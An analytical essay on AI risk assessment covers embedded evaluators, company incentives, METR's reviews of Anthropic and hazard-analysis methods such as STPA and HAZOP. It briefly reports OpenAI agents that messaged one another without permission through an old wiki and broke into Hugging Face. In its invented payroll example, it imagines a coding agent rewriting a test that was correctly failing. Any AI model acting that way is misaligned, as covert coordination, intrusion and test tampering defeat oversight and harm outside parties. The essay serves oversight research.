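By late September, two companies had committed to hosting embedded evaluators. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk assessors. Sam Altman of OpenAI committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues describe Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft only as generally supportive. They mention no similar promise from Google or Meta, although both took part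 in METR's report.

### Security, cost and independence

An evaluator inside the company will learn more of its secrets than one who tests a model from outside. They might accidentally overhear a conversation about an unrelated project or see a training method that competitors would like to copy. Charnock and colleagues also point to legal risks, citing a US court order that required the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. If embedding evaluators stays voluntary, the companies that accept it risk lawsuits and bad publicity that their competitors avoid.

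Having evaluators work on site can also improve security. Remote access to a model's internals means sending sensitive material or login details over the internet, where thieves may get them. On site, the company can supply the computers, record what evaluators open and check what they take away. It can also require evaluators to wait before joining a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners, for instance, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised.

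These precautions make missing causes harder to find. If evaluators may examine only the systems named in their contract, the contract becomes a new system boundary, and a problem outside it stays hidden. Charnock and colleagues would let evaluators request anything else they need and require the company to give reasons for a refusal. Evaluators could then challenge the boundary, but the company would still decide whether to grant their requests.

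The work is also expensive. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in computing credits on the OpenAI investigation, or roughly $300 per transcript, although some of that went on analysing the agents' messages. The investigators planned to spend two days on site for this single incident and needed six. A continuous review of a whole company would cost much more and need people who are already in short supply. Axios reported in July that fast development and rising computing costs were putting pressure on the researchers who test these models. An organisation that sends its best staff to work inside one developer may have to do fewer tests elsewhere.

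Charnock and colleagues expect the benefits of continuous review to substantially outweigh the costs. This is plausible, since the Hugging Face incident made OpenAI pause some of its training, but nobody has measured it. It would be cheaper for evaluators to visit periodically and after any serious incident or major change. GovAI accepts this as a temporary step for companies and evaluators that can't yet manage continuous review.

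Independence is the hardest of the three problems to solve. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted the free computing credits, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. METR also acknowledges that it depends on good working relationships with developers. In the four-company report, that dependence influenced which redactions it challenged, and it held back some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions in both reports, but a reader can accept them and still suspect that a less dependent evaluator would have been harsher.

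Long stays could make this worse, because evaluators may become friendly with the people they assess or hope to work for the company later. Rotating them would help, but each replacement has to learn the company's systems from the beginning. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' coworkers outside the company review the findings, and that no payment depend on the result.

A legal requirement would make evaluators less dependent on a company's goodwill. Illinois's law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. But the audit covers compliance with the law's requirements, and a company could pass it with a framework that includes little about its unreleased models.

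## Incentives and reporting inside the organisation

The company that builds a model also decides how long to test it, what the tests cover and who sees the results. Pressure on those decisions can let a failure go unaddressed even when the staff are competent and nobody breaks a rule. Risk assessments rarely mention this pressure, and outsiders can't easily check for it because the company controls most of the evidence. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in late 2026, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

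### How an organisation can cause a failure

Suppose the email agent has a fault that sends a customer's file to a stranger in one run out of 1,000. The test team plans 3,000 runs, so its chance of seeing the fault at least once is:

1 − 0.999^3,000 ≈ 95%

Then the company brings the launch forward by a month, and the team has time for only 500 runs. The chance of seeing the fault drops to about 39%. If no file is misdirected during testing, the team can truthfully report "no misdirected files" after either number of runs. A careful report would give the number of runs, but it might not mention that the team had planned six times as many.

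A deadline can also narrow the scope of an assessment. The manager who promised the launch date may be the one who decides whether to include the payment software. Including it would add three weeks and might reveal a problem that takes even longer to fix. Leaving it out has no consequences for the manager unless something goes wrong later. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, point out that teams often have strong incentives to describe risks as manageable, because a higher rating may delay deployment or require spending on controls. A manager who leaves the payment software out may still sincerely believe that it is somebody else's job.

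Companies also write their own thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. The new threshold may well be better, but Anthropic revised a threshold that it has to apply to itself.

Even when staff find a problem, their warning may not reach the people who decide. For example, an engineer might describe an odd log entry to a team leader, who reduces it to one line for a manager with 40 other lines to read. In May, OpenAI staff saw agents communicating without permission, but the leaders of the July incident response didn't know about it. Moody (2026) reports in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that OpenAI's agents had used an old German wiki as a message board, and that OpenAI seems to have known this for many months before it became public in September.

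### Challenger and the harmless anomaly

Staff may also stop treating an anomaly as a warning because nothing bad has come of it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas escaped through it.

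Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights, starting in 1981, although the design allowed for no damage. Each time, NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol studied the damage, found reasons to think the joint still had a safety margin, and recorded the damage as an acceptable risk. They then expected similar damage on the next flight. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the engineers followed NASA's procedures for accepting a known risk, so a compliance audit would have found little wrong.

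The run of safe flights was weaker evidence than it seemed. Challenger's last launch was the shuttle programme's 25th. If a fault destroyed one shuttle in every 100 flights, 24 flights in a row would still end safely 79% of the time. Even if all 24 had flown with the same fault in the same conditions, their safe return would have shown with 95% confidence only that the risk was below about 12% per flight. The conditions were also different, because the morning of Challenger's last launch was much colder than that of any previous launch.

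On the evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the officials who made the final decision did not know the engineers had objected.

Another sociologist, Charles Perrow, objected in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan's explanation substituted culture for power. The engineers' protest supports him, since at least some of them didn't see the damage as normal, and managers with a schedule to keep overruled them. Both accounts could be partly right, because the acceptance built up over years and the overruling took one evening. But the remedies differ. If staff have stopped noticing an anomaly, a newcomer who reviews the old reports may help. If they have noticed it and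 their manager won't listen, they need someone outside that manager's control who can stop the launch.

### Risk measured against competitors

Competition can also change how much risk a company accepts. Some developers look at marginal risk, as OpenAI did before it published gpt-oss. Suppose a rule allows a company to release a model up to 10% riskier than the riskiest comparable model on the market, and several companies take turns using the full allowance. If the risk starts at 1, the first release raises it to 1.1. The developer of the second model compares it with the first and raises the risk to 1.21. After the tenth release, the risk is:

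1.1^10 ≈ 2.6

All ten assessments pass, and none contains an error. Each uses the current market as its baseline, so none includes the total increase. A fixed limit of 1.5 would have blocked the fifth release, which brought the risk to 1.61. The figure of 2.6 depends on companies using the whole allowance. If each release were only 2% riskier than the last, ten releases would raise the risk by 22%. Better safeguards could also lower the risk.

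The 10% rule is hypothetical, but several real frameworks let a company take its competitors into account. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. OpenAI reasons that the other release would already have raised the risk, which limits what its own safeguards can achieve.

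Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is less specific. Under it, the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, because some measures do little for society unless they are widespread.

In version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, a commitment to delay development depends partly on whether the company has a significant lead. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace and those who paused could no longer do useful safety research. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, who criticises version 3 for abandoning unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Dario Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility. His broader strategy, a "race to the top", is to show that a company can build AI responsibly,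 and he thinks this works much better if that company is at the frontier. He also listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including strong biological safeguards and the delay of its Mythos model.

These arguments are strongest for misuse. An attacker can choose among all the available models, so strict safeguards on one achieve little if an equally capable model has none. The arguments are much weaker for accidents inside a company. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the existence of a competitor's riskier model would not have reduced the damage.

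OpenAI's conditions would rule out the 10% rule if the company applied them strictly. But more protective safeguards don't guarantee a safer model. Suppose a competitor's safeguards stop 50% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 60%, but OpenAI's model gives twice as much help with the requests that get through. The harm from OpenAI's model is then 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, which is 60% more than the competitor's 0.5. Only the condition about overall risk could prevent that release, and OpenAI decides for itself what counts as a meaningful increase.

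### Who controls the evidence

METR reviewed several of Anthropic's claims about risk during 2026. In May, METR (2026) published its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate and relied on other evidence, including its own evaluations. Anthropic had drawn on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a negative answer. Its argument also left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

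The terms of METR's later work varied. In September, METR (2026) summarised its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered one part of the August report. On 5 November, METR then published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and the longer *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

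| METR's work | Access | Anthropic's rights over the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5.1 evaluation, September | Mainly information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, plus 10 working days with the model | Could edit METR's draft; METR approved the final text |
| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal report only | Could veto publication or redact any part; redacted nothing |
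| Automated research review, November | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had done so |
| Acceleration assessment, November | Eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, with internal data and about 15 interviews | Same terms as the other November review; redacted most of the key evidence |

The October reviewers state that they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's check of the text. Mowshowitz summarises their review as questioning the report's methodology but affirming that the risk is low. A company's veto still matters when it goes unused, because a blocked review may leave no public trace, and readers would then see only the reviews the company allowed. The November terms were better in this respect because METR could tell readers about redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

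Access also determines which errors a reviewer can find. One of the eight claims in Anthropic's argument about misalignment is that its threat modelling is sufficient, and the company devotes about two pages of the report to it. Reviewers who have only the report can judge whether the argument holds together. To find a cause of failure that Anthropic missed, they would have to think of it themselves, without access to the company's systems.

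Anthropic does publish some bad news about itself. According to a blog post on the security aspects of the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, which worsened its assessment of chemical and biological risk.

#### A factor of two

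Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for the acceleration assessment from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

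With this access, METR could compare the public August report with the private one. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

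Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate, so it wasn't false. But readers of the public report could not tell how close Anthropic thought it was to the factor of two, which is the threshold in the company's policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold applies when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause.

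METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but disagreed about the threshold, which it thought the models had plausibly already crossed. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded from the published text that Anthropic had crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

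#### The redactions

METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

The public can check only part of this. In METR's main analysis, a combined benchmark score rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices of method gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The public data is therefore compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly three times the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that someone with data only on released models could argue for a single jump followed by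 progress at the old rate. The scores of Anthropic's internal models make that much harder to believe.

Anthropic told METR that it had made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, also called the details commercially sensitive and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers would have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

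Anthropic's reason is plausible, and it is partly a safety reason if faster research at other companies would be dangerous. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and readers can't tell which purpose a particular redaction serves. A government body that doesn't sell AI could read the full text without helping competitors. Mowshowitz similarly suggests that Congress subpoena the company, though he accepts the redactions if there would have been no report without them.

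In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes flatly that it is not. Gyges cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR's public disagreements in May and November are evidence that it doesn't simply repeat what Anthropic tells it, but they are a fairly mild test of its independence because each time METR accepted that the risk was low. A finding that stopped a release would have harmed Anthropic far more, and these reviews can't show how either side would have behaved in that case.

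### David Robinson's departure from OpenAI

Former employees sometimes describe what documents leave out. David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 launches at OpenAI, resigned in early October 2026 after three and a half years there (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He wrote in an essay in The Atlantic that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. He told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

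Robinson also criticised OpenAI's practice of releasing products, then looking for problems and improving the guardrails. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. He cited the Hugging Face breach and called for standards like those of nuclear power.

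OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reports that the company had delayed a model release over safety concerns. This shows that safety concerns can delay a release at OpenAI, but one delay is little evidence of how often they do.

Robinson's job gave him a good view of how the company prepared its safety reports, so his account deserves some weight. But he is one witness, and a rushed schedule doesn't prove that a particular test would have caught a particular failure. The Hugging Face breach is also a weak example of launch pressure, because OpenAI never planned to launch the model behind most of it. It better fits his criticism of trial and error. To test his claim about deadlines, an investigator would need OpenAI's records of which tests staff planned, which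 they dropped or shortened, and what they found when they had more time.

### Can an assessment include incentives?

Nuclear engineers have tried to put organisational conditions into their calculations. In 2005 the NRC published SPAR-H, a method for estimating how often plant operators make mistakes. An analyst starts with a base rate, which is 1 in 100 for diagnosing a problem, and multiplies it by factors for conditions such as stress and training. Barely adequate time multiplies the rate by 10. Poor "work processes", a category that includes safety culture and management support, double it. An operator facing both would have an estimated error rate of:

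0.01 × 10 × 2 = 20%

The multipliers come largely from older methods and expert judgement, not from counts of errors at well-run and badly run plants. The 20% figure is therefore a rough guide at best.

Davoudian, Wu and Apostolakis took a different approach in the 1990s. Their Work Process Analysis Model concerns failures that share an organisational cause. Suppose a plant has two pumps, each with a 1% chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in 10,000 times. But if half of each pump's failures come from poor maintenance that disables both at once, both fail about once in 200 times. Zahra Mohaghegh and colleagues (2009) developed a related method for aircraft maintenance that combines a simulation of how an organisation changes over time with a conventional accident model.

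The pump example also applies to AI. A developer may count testing, monitoring and incident response as three separate layers of protection. But if the same deadline shortens the tests, delays the monitoring and leaves the response team short of staff, the layers will tend to fail together. Multiplying their failure rates as though they were independent would then greatly understate the risk.

There is also a case for leaving organisational factors out of the calculation and handling them through governance. Serious accidents are too rare to show how much a given management practice changes the risk, and a precise-looking multiplier could hide how little is known. The NRC largely takes this approach. Its guidance on using risk estimates in licensing decisions gives organisational performance as an example of an influence that analysts can't yet explicitly assess. Its inspectors instead check,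 among other things, whether staff feel free to raise concerns and whether the plant fixes the problems they report.

Vaughan's account also suggests that if NASA had asked its engineers in 1985 to rate their own handling of O-ring damage, many would probably have rated it as normal. Murphy and Matthews try to reduce this bias by replacing overall judgements with 64 observable factors, such as how often security incidents occur and how thorough the documentation is. Staff can check these more easily than they can rate their own culture. However, the framework is mainly for organisations outside the AI industry. It also adds up scores, which would understate the danger when one deadline weakens several protections at once.

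An assessor can still include the effects of pressure without measuring anybody's motives. In the email example, suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent has the one-in-1,000 fault. The full test of 3,000 runs misses such a fault 5% of the time, and the shortened test of 500 runs misses it 61% of the time. The chance that the agent has the fault and still passes is then:

- full test: 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%
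- shortened test: 0.10 × 0.61 ≈ 6%

If the company's records show that it shortened testing before half of its past launches, the forecast for the next launch should be about 3%, not the 0.5% the test plan implies. The company could keep similar records of alerts that staff closed as harmless and of warnings that never reached the person who approved the release.

Including these numbers makes the estimate more honest, but it doesn't make anyone finish the tests. That requires someone with the authority to refuse a release after 500 runs, and few of the frameworks SaferAI scored give anyone that independence.

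## How to search a threat model for missing causes

Safety engineers have methods for finding causes that nobody has listed. Each gives analysts a fixed set of questions to ask about every part of a system, so the results depend less on what occurs to them. Two of the methods below come from older industries, and the third was designed for AI. In comparisons with other methods on conventional systems, the newer industrial method found hazards that the others missed, but it also missed some that they found.

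### A coding agent with a narrow threat model

Suppose a company sells payroll software to 300 businesses, and a coding agent writes most of the changes to it. The agent runs on a base model from an outside developer and downloads ready-made code from a public package registry. A smaller model, which the company fine-tuned on its old code reviews, approves or blocks each change. A release manager decides when a new version goes to customers and earns a bonus for meeting the announced dates.

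The company's threat model has two components, the base model and a malicious user. It includes only one path to harm, in which the user asks for a backdoor into the software and the model writes it. It omits failures that start with the registry, the helper or the manager's bonus.

### STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a way of finding harmful instructions, including those from parts working exactly as designed. In a planned test described in the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna blocked the dummy's path, so the software fired a live missile from a better position instead. Nothing had broken, so a search for broken parts would have missed the danger.

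Analysts can start with a rough description of the system and add detail later. They first name the losses they want to prevent, which for the payroll company might be stolen bank details and unpaid wages. Then they name the hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions, such as "customers are running code that nobody has approved". Leveson and Thomas advise against mentioning individual components at this stage. Analysts who wrote "the registry supplies a malicious package" would already have settled on one cause and could easily overlook others.

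The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who directs what and which information comes back. In table form, the payroll company's might look like this:

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executives | Set release dates; set the manager's bonus | Whether releases were on time |
| Release manager | Release a version | The helper's verdict, "pass" or "block" |
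| Helper model | Pass a change | The changed code |
| Coding agent | Edit code; install a package | Test results |

Control here includes a boss setting priorities, whether or not anyone obeys. Drawing the diagram can expose problems before the analysis begins. In this case, the executives learn whether a release was on time but not whether it was safe, and nobody tells the manager which packages have changed.

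In the third step, analysts take each control action and ask four questions about it. For "release a version", the answers might be:

| Could harm follow if the action is... | Example |
| --- | --- |
| absent? | The manager holds back an urgent security fix until the next scheduled release |
| given when it shouldn't be? | The manager releases a version that contains a malicious package |
| too early, too late or out of order? | The manager releases a version before the overnight pay tests finish |
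| stopped too soon or kept up too long? | A gradual release continues after the first customers report wrong wages |

The last question applies only to actions that take time, such as a gradual release. With six control actions, the diagram gives up to 24 questions. Leveson and Thomas state that the four categories provably cover every way a control action can be unsafe, but analysts can't ask about an action they left off the diagram.

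Finally, the analysts work out why each unsafe action might happen. A controller may break down, follow a bad rule, receive an unsafe instruction from another controller, or misunderstand the situation. The manager might release a version early because of the bonus, or because they wrongly believe the helper's "pass" covers the pay tests. The helper might pass a dangerous change because the old reviews it learned from rarely discussed packages. The analysts also consider correct instructions that don't take effect, for example when the manager tries to stop a release that the servers have already queued.

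This last step depends heavily on the analysts' imagination. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure for it, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to let reviewers check for gaps.

The output is a list of unsafe actions, each with its possible causes and the hazard it could lead to. Analysts can turn each entry into a rule, such as "the manager must not release a version until the pay tests finish".

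STPA is weaker at finding influences that nobody thinks of as control or feedback. For example, a control diagram of OpenAI's July 2026 test would probably have shown packages going to each agent, but not the messages that agents left one another in the package service. STPA also gives no probabilities. Because it is a worst-case method, analysts list an unsafe action even if a safeguard would normally catch it. They need another way to decide which entries matter most.

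### HAZOP

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team asks how each flow in a system could differ from what the designers intended. The method comes from the chemical industry, where the flows are liquids and gases in pipes, but engineers also use it for data flows. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual team as a leader and five or six analysts from different disciplines.

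The team needs a fairly detailed design, because they can identify a deviation only by comparing it with a stated intention. For each flow, they write down the intention and go through a list of guide words. If a guide word suggests a deviation that could happen, they record its causes and consequences.

One flow in the payroll example runs from the registry to the agent. The agent is supposed to receive the package it asked for, and the company is supposed to release the version the helper reviewed.

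| Guide word | Deviation | Possible consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | The registry is down | The agent writes its own encryption code and makes mistakes |
| More | The package brings 60 others with it | Customers get code that nobody reviewed |
| Less | The agent gets an old copy without the latest security fix | A known flaw goes to customers |
| Other than | The agent gets an attacker's package with a similar name | The attacker can read bank details |
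| Late | An update arrives after the helper's review | The company releases code that the helper never checked |

Only the "other than" row starts with an attacker. With STPA, analysts might have found some of these failures by asking when it would be unsafe to install a package. The guide words focus analysts on what arrives, which tends to produce more detail about a single connection. The team would then do the same for the other flows. For example, applying "less" to the information that goes from the helper to the manager produces a review that reduces every warning to the single word "pass".

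At the end, the team has a table of deviations with their causes, their consequences and any changes it recommends.

HAZOP teams can easily miss harm from a design that works as intended. The executives wanted the manager to care about dates, and the manager does, so the bonus isn't a deviation. A team might identify the bonus as a cause by asking why the manager released a version without the pay tests, but only if someone keeps asking "why" after finding the immediate cause. Teams also usually consider one deviation at a time, so they may miss a failure that requires both a swapped package and a skipped test.

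### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for assessing the risks of general-purpose AI, based on the risk analysis used for nuclear plants and spacecraft. Assessors start with the properties of the AI system and trace their effects into society, so they can identify harms that occur far from the company developing it.

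They need a description of the system and its safeguards, any available test results, and people who know the relevant fields. They then go through four categories:

- capabilities, such as planning a long coding job
- domain knowledge that could enable harm, such as how attackers exploit software flaws
- affordances, which are the system's inputs, configuration and surroundings, such as its access to the registry
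- impact domains, the areas of life where harm ends up, such as people's finances or privacy

The assessors imagine each item at the highest level plausible for this system, keep everything else the same, and ask what new harm becomes possible. Wisakanto and colleagues call this bottleneck analysis. If the coding agent were much better at planning, for example, it might get around a block on a package by copying the code from another site.

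The assessors also consider what could go wrong if the system does a task well and, separately, what could go wrong if it does the task badly. An agent that is very good at getting tests to pass might rewrite a test that was correctly failing. A weaker agent might request a package that doesn't exist, and an attacker could then create one with that name. More thorough assessments also consider pairs of properties. An agent that knows about software flaws and has access to the registry might be able to break into it, which neither property would allow alone.

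Next, the assessors trace paths in both directions. A forward path might begin with registry access and lead through a malicious package, a "pass" from the helper and an early release to stolen bank details. A backward path starts with the harm, say thousands of people not getting their wages on payday, and works back through what must have happened. Besides a wrong calculation, many customers would have to install the faulty version just before payday, with no quick way to go back to the old one. The assessors may then notice that all 300 customers update on the same night, which is easy to overlook when studying only the agent.

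Each path gets a severity level from 1 to 6 and a likelihood band. The bands run from odds of 1 in 10 or better down to less than one in a trillion. The assessors can estimate a path's likelihood by multiplying its steps. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that the agent installs a malicious package, a 50% chance that the helper then passes it, and a 25% chance that the manager releases the version before anyone notices. The yearly chance that the package reaches customers is:

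0.02 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.25%, or 1 in 400

The assessors must record their evidence and assumptions for each step, so a reader can see that the 25% is a guess about a manager with a deadline, and can try a higher figure.

The method produces a report card, a grid that sorts scenarios by severity and likelihood, and a log of the reasoning. Two rules deliberately push the results upwards. The report card gives the highest risk level in each group of properties, because an average could hide one very dangerous path behind several mild ones. If a team still disagrees after discussing its reasons, it uses the highest estimate.

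None of the four categories directly concerns how the company is run. An assessor could count the manager's bonus as part of the system's surroundings or as a step in a path, but would have to think of it first. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may fix on the categories and examples they are given and fail to imagine unusual risks. They also chose breadth over depth, and a full assessment takes a lot of time and expertise.

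There is still little evidence for the method, mainly comments from expert reviewers, who liked the two-way tracing and the separate treatment of competence and incompetence. The workbook that guides assessors was an early version in its first user tests, and the paper defers studies of how well it covers the possible hazards.

### What each method adds

The original threat model has no terms for any of the failures in this table. "Yes" means that a step in the method leads fairly directly to the failure, and "perhaps" means that analysts could describe the failure but would need to follow up an answer or think of it themselves.

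| New failure | STPA | HAZOP | Wisakanto and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent installs an attacker's package | Yes, from "install a package" | Yes, from "other than" | Yes, from affordances |
| A package changes after the helper reviews it | Perhaps, as a reason for an unsafe release | Yes, from "late" | Perhaps, as a step in a path |
| The helper passes package changes it never learned to check | Yes, from "pass a change" | Perhaps, from "less" applied to its comments | Yes, from incompetence |
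| The manager skips the pay tests to earn the bonus | Yes, from a mistimed release | Perhaps, if the team asks why | Perhaps, as a step in a path |
| The agent rewrites a test that was right to fail | Yes, from "edit code" | Perhaps, from "other than" applied to test results | Yes, from competence |
| All customers install a faulty version on the same night | Perhaps, from the timing of a release | Perhaps, from "more" applied to releases | Yes, working back from unpaid wages |

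Because the case is invented, the table can't show how often real analysts would find these failures, but it does suggest a sensible order for using the three methods. STPA is a good place to start because it is the only one whose diagram would normally include the manager's decisions and bonus. The company could then use HAZOP on its riskiest connections, such as the one to the registry, where details matter. Finally, it could check both analyses by working backwards from the worst harms.

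### Does STPA find more than older methods?

Most comparisons set STPA against two older techniques. In fault tree analysis, engineers start with an accident and work back through the combinations of events that could cause it. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the ways each component can fail and work forward to the effects.

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every evaluation, STPA found all the causes the older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. Leveson developed STPA, and other researchers' results are less one-sided.

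In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students into three groups. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision-warning system. The students looked for software safety requirements, meaning what the software must or must not do for the system to be safe.

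| Method | Share of all requirements | Share of all types of requirement | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23.1% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA had the highest figure for both shares, but the students also spent the most time on it, which contradicts the claim that it costs less. They found only about 10% more requirements per minute with STPA than with FMEA. The students were beginners with two hours for each task, and only one group tried each combination of method and system, so a strong group could have made a method look better than it is.

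The first column shows each method's share of the three methods' combined output. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call these figures "recall", which normally means the share of a common list that each method found. But the figures add up to exactly 100%, so either no two methods produced the same requirement or the total counts shared ones more than once. The column therefore can't show whether STPA found what the others did. The total also leaves out any requirement that no method found.

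Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA and FMEA on one system, which warns a driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver doesn't react. They found 30 distinct hazards: 13 with both methods, 9 only with STPA and 8 only with FMEA. STPA missed those last 8, so the claim that it always finds everything the older methods find is wrong.

The counts depend on how finely the analysts divide hazards. In the paper's matching table, two broad STPA hazards correspond to two FMEA hazards each, so 11 STPA hazards, not 9, have no FMEA counterpart. The study covers only one system, and Sulaman and colleagues present it as a qualitative comparison. Overall, they found similar kinds of hazard with both methods, but STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for lost or delayed messages between components.

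Other evidence favours STPA. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe a case study of an aircraft's wheel brakes in which Leveson and colleagues used STPA to find hazards that the standard aviation process had omitted. Most of these hazards involved software, people or operations. Leveson and Thomas report cases in which analysts studied a system without knowing it had already had an accident. Only the analysts using STPA found the cause. The slides *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* list a blind study of this kind by the Electric Power Research Institute, on a coolant injection system.

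A blind test is more convincing than a count of hazards, because there is a real cause to find and the analysts can't steer their analysis towards it. But finding the cause of one accident is weak evidence about how many other causes the same analysts missed.

STPA therefore seems worth using, particularly where components exchange many messages, as AI agents do. The collision-avoidance study gives stronger support for using two methods, since either one alone would have missed more than a quarter of the hazards. All these comparisons were made on conventional machines, so the proportions could be quite different for a coding agent.

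### Does the omission only move?

All three methods start from a description of the system, and someone has to decide what goes into it. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge this when they call a system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst". If the payroll company drew only the agent and the helper, three control actions would remain, and its analysts could answer all 12 questions about them without ever considering the release manager.

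Something like this may have happened in the collision-avoidance study. Neither method identified a hazard involving human error, and Sulaman and colleagues suggest that the system has little human input. Yet one of its two main functions is to warn a driver. Their diagram shows the sensors, controllers and brakes, but not the driver. If both analyses relied on that diagram, adding a second method could not have made up for the driver's absence.

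So the objection is correct that these methods can't guarantee completeness, but moving an omission can make it easier to find. The original threat model gave readers no reason to think about packages. Once "install a package" is on a diagram, the packages must come from somewhere, so the registry appears at least as something outside the boundary. It has changed from an absent variable to a fixed one, and a reviewer can now ask who controls it.

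Analysts can do this systematically by listing everything that crosses the boundary, then asking who could change it and whether a change could cause one of the losses. If so, they move the boundary out by one step and repeat the questions. For the payroll company, the next step beyond the registry is the people who maintain the packages, who belong in the analysis because they could insert malicious code. The step after that might be the registry's internet provider. Its failure would only cut off the supply of packages, which the guide word "no" already covers, so the analysts can reasonably stop there.

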